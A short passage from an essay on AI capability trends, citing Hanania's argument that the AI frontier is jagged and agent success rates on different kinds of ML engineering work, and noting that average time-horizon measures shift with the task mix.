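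Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited the METR and ECI trends as evidence that transformative AI was close. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports Hanania's description of the frontier as jagged. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to serve models to users. The average horizon could therefore rise or fall with the mix of work researchers give the agents, even if the models stayed the same.
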